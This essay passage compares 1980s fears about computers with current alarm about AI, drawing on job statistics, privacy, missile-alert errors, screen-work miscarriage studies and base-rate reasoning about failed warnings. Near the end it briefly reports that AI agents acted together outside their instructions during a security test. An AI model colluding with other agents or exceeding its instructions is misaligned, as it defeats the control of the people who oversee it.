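A year later the Abundance Institute published a longer case against AI alarm. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) define a technopanic as an "intense" public, political and academic response to new media or technologies. A response can meet that definition without being exaggerated. They also grant that AI systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics have argued calmly. They object to a style of writing, and tell readers to look out for talk of godlike powers, references to films such as *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping controls that don't mention the drawbacks.

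Much of their explanation concerns incentives. They think some organizations raise money and attention by warning of extinction, and that AI companies issue similar warnings because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Newspapers also gain readers. An editor at The Guardian said an article on the worst outcomes of AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best. These incentives are some reason to distrust the volume of alarm, but they don't determine whether a given warning is correct.

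Weiss-Blatt and colleagues disagree with The Western Journal about the history. They point out that Facebook's critics never accused Mark Zuckerberg of risking human extinction, and that Zuckerberg never warned of it either. They therefore call the backlash against AI "unprecedented." If they are right, it is harder to argue that this backlash repeats earlier ones.

More recent versions of the argument usually make the general claim that people always fear new technology, although computerphobia is the main example in The Western Journal. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) treats predictions of catastrophe as wrong and as an obstacle to important technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) opens with a list of ways people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilization. The list includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation,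 global warming and AI, but not computers. In October 2026 Anslow was still adding precedents, with a post about a computer that upset mathematicians' idea of a proof in 1976.

The argument that fears about automation and jobs always prove wrong was later used to dismiss computerphobia, but it was already common before computerphobia had a name. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits John Maynard Keynes with observing in 1930 that fears of automation had proved wrong "in every instance." But the Pessimists Archive lists Keynes among the worried, for saying that "we are being afflicted with a new disease", technological unemployment. Keynes thought the unemployment was real but temporary. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that fears of automation had troubled people for 150 years and had always proved groundless.

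### AI anxiety as a measurement and a diagnosis

Psychologists have begun to measure anxiety about AI much as earlier psychologists measured anxiety about computers. The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang developed around 2019, has 21 statements. Eight are about learning to use AI and would have been familiar to Rubin's readers. Six are about AI replacing people or making them dependent, four are about misuse and loss of control, and three are about the unease that humanlike robots can cause. A person who found AI easy to learn but strongly agreed with the other thirteen statements would still score above the neutral midpoint. Researchers can confuse that person with a nervous beginner if they report only a single total instead of separate scores for the four groups.

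Popular accounts blur the distinction too. Cleveland Clinic's *Technophobia* describes an overwhelming fear of technology, such as computers, cell phones or "the powers of artificial intelligence," though it distinguishes this from mere reluctance to learn. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots* (2017) applied the word "technophobes" much more widely, to over a third of the people in a study. They were more likely than others to have anxiety-related mental health problems and to fear losing their jobs to technology. The second result is unsurprising, since the researcher had selected them for fearing robots and AI. Surveys in the 1980s counted a similar proportion of people, about a third, as computerphobic.

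An essay published by the Social Science Research Council goes further and describes warnings of an AI apocalypse as expressing "repressed ancient anxieties" that are of less concern to policymakers. Critics of the research on computerphobia had objected to a similar treatment of worries about computers as symptoms of anxiety.

### The case for discounting the alarm

A careful defender of the argument from past panics can make it without calling anyone paranoid or claiming that AI is harmless. The defender can accept Andreessen's concession and start from the reasons people overestimate the harm a new technology will do. One reason is that losses are easier to picture than gains. A typist in 1980 could point to the word processor that might replace her, but nobody could point to jobs that did not exist yet. The Pessimists Archive makes this point about employment, and Steve Jobs made a similar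 one about uses in a 1985 interview, when he said that Alexander Graham Bell could not have told anyone how the telephone would affect the world. Alarming stories also attract readers, and the people who spread them seldom suffer for being wrong. Rational Optimist Society's *Meet the 7 deadly cynics that kill tech*, an interview with Anslow, includes this complaint. We should therefore expect more alarm about any new technology than the facts justify, even when the people raising it are sincere and well informed.

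Computerphobia suits this argument because it closely resembles the present case. Computers are the direct ancestors of AI systems, many people remember the episode, and the computerphobes John Leo described already feared job losses and an accidental world war. Computers then spread everywhere without causing such a war or permanent mass unemployment, and few people would now give them up. The defender would say that if governments had held computers back until everyone felt reassured, the public would have lost the benefits without knowing what it had missed.

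Acting on a false alarm can also do great harm. McKenzie blames the fear of overpopulation for forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, and argues that stifling AI would kill people whom new drugs could have saved. The defender concludes that widespread alarm alone should carry little weight. People who want to stop or slow AI would have to say how it differs from the computer, support that with evidence about AI systems, and show that the danger is large enough to justify what everyone would give up.

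## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Only some of the fears about computers in the 1980s came to nothing, though the argument for discounting alarm about AI assumes that they all did. Four of them had quite different outcomes. Three were on John Leo's 1980 list in Discover (lost jobs, lost privacy and a war started by technical error), and trade unionists soon added the fear that office screens harmed pregnancies.

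### What became of the fears

Computers did not cause lasting mass unemployment. The Census Bureau's 1984 survey implies that almost 100 million American adults had jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* puts total employment in 2025 at 170.3 million. The population also grew, and the later figure counts people with two jobs twice. Even so, the economists who wondered in the 1980s whether full employment would ever be possible again were too pessimistic.

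Typists did much worse. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that the number of full-time word processors and typists fell from 282,000 in 2000 to 183,000 in 2006. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 40,400 in 2025 and expects about a third of those jobs to disappear by 2035. Computers were a large part of the reason. In its projections for 2002 to 2012, the Bureau expected advances in computing, scanning and voice recognition to reduce demand for typists, telephone operators and most kinds of secretary.

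Recent trends would not have warned these workers in 1980. Leon (1982) found in *Occupational winners and losers* that American employment grew by 15.6 million between 1972 and 1980, and that 20 of about 235 occupations, including secretaries, accounted for almost half of the growth. Anyone extending that trend would have told the suspicious secretaries in Friedrich's article not to worry. The Western Journal's claim that fears about jobs never come true is reasonable for total employment but wrong for typists. Many typists presumably found other work, though the figures don't show what it paid.

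Fears about privacy largely came true, at least as a prediction of what companies would collect. Most people Louis Harris polled in 1983 thought it would be easy to assemble a file on them, and phone companies, banks and websites now routinely collect most of what such a file would contain. People disagree about how much harm this does, and many accept it in exchange for services they like.

Computer monitoring of workers had already begun by 1981. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) described terminals that let managers see what an employee had done second by second. An insurance office worker complained that "the tube is gonna tally what you've worked every minute." At one chain of discount stores, a computer chose which debtor each bill collector should pursue next. Some collectors invented entries to keep up, so their managers saw high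 productivity figures that the month's revenue did not match.

Employees in the Bell telephone system organized a Job Pressures Day to protest this kind of supervision, and their union and AT&T agreed to set up joint committees to discuss new technology. Zuboff noticed that managers often dismissed quieter protests as "resistance to change", though employees might have no other way to object to what the change had done to their jobs. Critics of research on computer anxiety later made much the same complaint about psychologists.

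Leo presented accidental war as the most extravagant of the fears, but the kind of technical error that could start one had already happened. On November 9, 1979, screens at American command centers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. On June 3, 1980, six months before Leo's story, a faulty chip made the displays show missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines. Both times, officers checked satellite and radar data and found no sign of an attack. The Air Force then built a separate facility to test software away from the live system. No war followed, but people had been right to fear such errors, and the precautions may have helped.

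The health scare comes closest to being a plain mistake. It began in 1980, after a cluster of birth defects among the babies of women who used screens at the Toronto Star newspaper. *Investigation of Spontaneous Abortion Among Video Display Terminal Users* (Schnorr, Grajewski and colleagues, 1991) tested whether screen use was linked to miscarriage among telephone operators in eight southeastern states. It compared directory assistance operators, who looked up numbers on a video screen all day, with general operators, who had similar pay, hours and supervision but read numbers from a small display that gave off none of the very low frequency fields suspected of causing harm. The researchers interviewed 2,430 women and took their hours of screen use from company records, so the results did not depend on the women's memory of their hours.

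Among 882 pregnancies, the odds of a miscarriage were 0.93 times as high for screen users as for the other operators. Longer hours at the screen did not raise the risk. Reason's *VDT News* (1991) reports miscarriage rates of 14.8 percent for screen users and 15.9 percent for the others. The researchers found higher risks among heavy smokers and women with thyroid disorders, so their method could detect a danger.

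Schnorr and colleagues could not rule out a smaller risk of miscarriage, since the margin of error allowed for odds up to 38 percent higher. Lindbohm and colleagues (1992) also found no increase for screen work in general, but the odds were about three times as high for women whose screens had strong low-frequency magnetic fields as for those with weak ones. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Reproductive effects human evidence* takes the two studies to suggest that, if there was a risk, only a small proportion of screens may have caused it. Schnorr and colleagues also could not test whether stress at work caused miscarriages, because they had deliberately chosen two groups with similar jobs, and a computer counted and timed the calls of both.

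Screen work hurt people in less mysterious ways. Long hours of typing can strain the hands, wrists and neck, and the bill collectors Zuboff studied complained of tired eyes and mental strain. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner list video display terminals among 88 dangers that other writers had dismissed as false alarms. They think those who dismissed this one defined the risk too narrowly.

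### What failed warnings can show

Even if none of the four fears had come true, it would not follow that fears about AI won't either. In 2024 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed a version of this argument in which people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine. He objected that people have also worried too little about some things, such as tobacco and lead in gasoline. Anyone who treats AI as another false alarm has to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and hardly anyone who makes the argument tries to.

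A collection of old clippings like the Pessimists Archive can't supply the base rate, which is the share of warnings that prove right. Suppose two worlds each have 100 past warnings about new technologies, of which 20 proved right in the first world and 80 in the second. If an archivist in each world looks only for warnings that failed and stops after finding 15, the two archives will look the same. A visitor would learn far more from ten warnings drawn at random before anyone checked how they turned out, because on average two would have proved right in the first world and eight in the second.

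People who worry about AI sometimes make the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander admits he found this persuasive. The example is a good reason not to be certain that something is impossible, but one physicist's bad prediction is weak evidence of how likely dangerous AI is.

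Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms for cases in which regulators had acted against a danger and scientists later became highly confident that it did not exist. Only four qualified, including the 1976 US mass vaccination program against swine flu. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain and ozone depletion, and the evidence on another third was unsettled.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study of 88 warnings classified many risks as "real" on weak grounds, for instance by treating a reported statistical association as a known cause. Its definition of a false positive also leaves out alarms that no regulator acted on, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, which most people would call a false alarm. The 88 warnings were not a random sample, since they came from writers who were looking for overreaction, so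 they cannot give a base rate for new technologies. They do give a reason to check each item before accepting someone else's list of foolish fears.

"The Doomers Were Right", a 2025 essay by the blogger algon33, goes through warnings that are usually cited as silly and argues that most of them were accurate. It mentions that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution, and people who had books did stop memorizing long poems. algon33 concedes that the doomers (people who predict disaster) exaggerated and that the benefits were worth the losses, but adds that people in the past, who had different values, might not agree. Typists fit this pattern well, because the warning about their jobs was right and most people would still rather keep the word processor.

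Some readers replied that picking out warnings that came true is no better than picking out ones that failed. In their view, sceptics accept that new technologies do harm but think people tend to overestimate the threat, and only an unbiased sample could show whether that is so. Another reader thought the essay had mixed up two kinds of warning. Warnings that society will change for the worse often come true in some sense, but warnings of the end of the world have not, and the fear that AI will kill everyone belongs with the latter. This is a fair point against the essay, but it is less useful as evidence that AI is safe, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

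The readers also argued about the Y2K bug, a fault in software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on January 1, 2000. Warnings about the bug led programmers to spend years fixing the software. Very little went wrong, and many people now remember the warnings as a hoax. Some readers credited the fixes, but others replied that countries which did little about the bug also had few problems, perhaps because they had fewer old computers or used software that somebody else had fixed. Whoever is right, a warning that people heeded can look just like a false one afterwards, so an archivist could easily misclassify it.

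A better version of the argument from past panics doesn't need a base rate of failed warnings. If harmless technologies alarm people about as much as harmful ones do, then alarm is weak evidence of harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one new technology in ten is seriously harmful, and that 95 percent of the harmful ones and 90 percent of the harmless ones cause widespread alarm. Someone who learns only that a new technology has caused widespread alarm should raise their estimate of the chance of serious harm from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent.

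This supports the sceptics' view that headlines and polls showing worry should count for little, but it does not support going below 10 percent, as people do when they treat alarm as a sign that a technology is probably safe. It also applies only to alarm that comes without a mechanism or a measurement. A warning that comes with either can be investigated, as Schnorr and colleagues did with the one about screens.

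*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) offers an explanation for why alarm about new technology keeps coming back. The paper is mainly about children and media, and begins with a pediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In Orben's cycle, the public starts to worry about a new technology, and politicians take up the concern but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with crude questions about whether the new one is good or bad for children. Before they reach useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to that.

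A panic can end without anyone finding out whether it was justified. This may have happened with computerphobia, if LaFrance is right that worries about cyberspace replaced it. In that case, its end is not evidence that the fears were wrong. Orben thinks much of the research that panics produce is wasteful, but also expects that inventors will sooner or later produce a technology that really is harmful, and fears that by the time its effects are clear it will be too entrenched to control easily. In 2025, Orben and J. Nathan Matias made a similar complaint about AI. According to the University of Cambridge, they argued that companies release products to millions of people before finishing basic safety tests, and then use the lack of firm evidence to resist regulation.

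### Likenesses and differences

Some of the present unease about AI resembles computerphobia, because people tend to distrust what they did not grow up with. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler study how personal experience affects which technologies people think corrupt the young, but they make no claim about whether those technologies do harm. The same caution is right for AI, since a fear that comes from unfamiliarity can still be correct.

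Worries about status have also returned. Zuboff described a bank that gave its twenty credit analysts a system to do their routine calculations. Six months later, none of them had used it. "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" one asked. An analyst could say the same about a chatbot today, and might mean that the chatbot does the job badly, that the work is enjoyable, or that an employer who sees the chatbot doing it may want fewer analysts.

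In the 1980s, as now, people close to the technology were generally more optimistic about it than the public. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. Experts know more about AI, but they are also more likely to earn a living from it. The computer makers who advertised relief for computer anxiety likewise had a financial interest in computers.

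So far, AI's effect on jobs looks rather like the personal computer's, with little change in the total and losses in particular occupations. HRD America reported in December 2026 that US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although payrolls had shrunk by 6,000. According to Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one for every 800 American jobs. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it when it is the cause. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, though a graphic designer who has lost a job may not be able to take one of those. These figures are weak evidence about the next twenty years, since secretaries' prospects also looked good in 1980.

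The comparison is weakest where AI is more than a tool people have to learn. Practice and training suited people who were nervous about using a computer. Some people are nervous about AI in the same way, and a patient colleague can probably help them. But the main fears about AI are that it will take people's jobs, that criminals or governments will misuse it, or that powerful systems will escape human control. Someone who becomes good at using AI has no less reason to fear these things.

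Charles Rubin told beginners in 1983 that they were in charge, not the computer. This was true of someone using a home computer alone, because it did nothing until its owner typed a command. It was already doubtful for Zuboff's bill collectors, whose computer assigned their next task, though managers had decided that it should. Rubin's claim fits some AI systems even less well. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had acted together outside their instructions during a security test. Telling users they are in charge does little to address the worry that a system may do something neither its user nor its maker intended.

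Using the technology is also a weaker test of fears about AI than it was of computerphobia. A beginner who was afraid of breaking the computer could press a few keys and find that it still worked. Someone who fears what much more capable systems will do cannot settle the matter by using present ones, however well they behave. Sceptics can fairly complain that this makes the fear hard to refute. They can ask for predictions that could turn out false, and for experiments on present systems that would at least provide evidence for or against it.

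Some of the most alarming warnings about AI come from people who build it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. The 1980s had critics who knew computers well, such as Joseph Weizenbaum, but the head of IBM was not warning that personal computers might kill everyone. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues may be right that some of the signers were partly advertising their products, but that would be a sales motive rather than computerphobia, and Rubin's advice to read the documentation would not address it.
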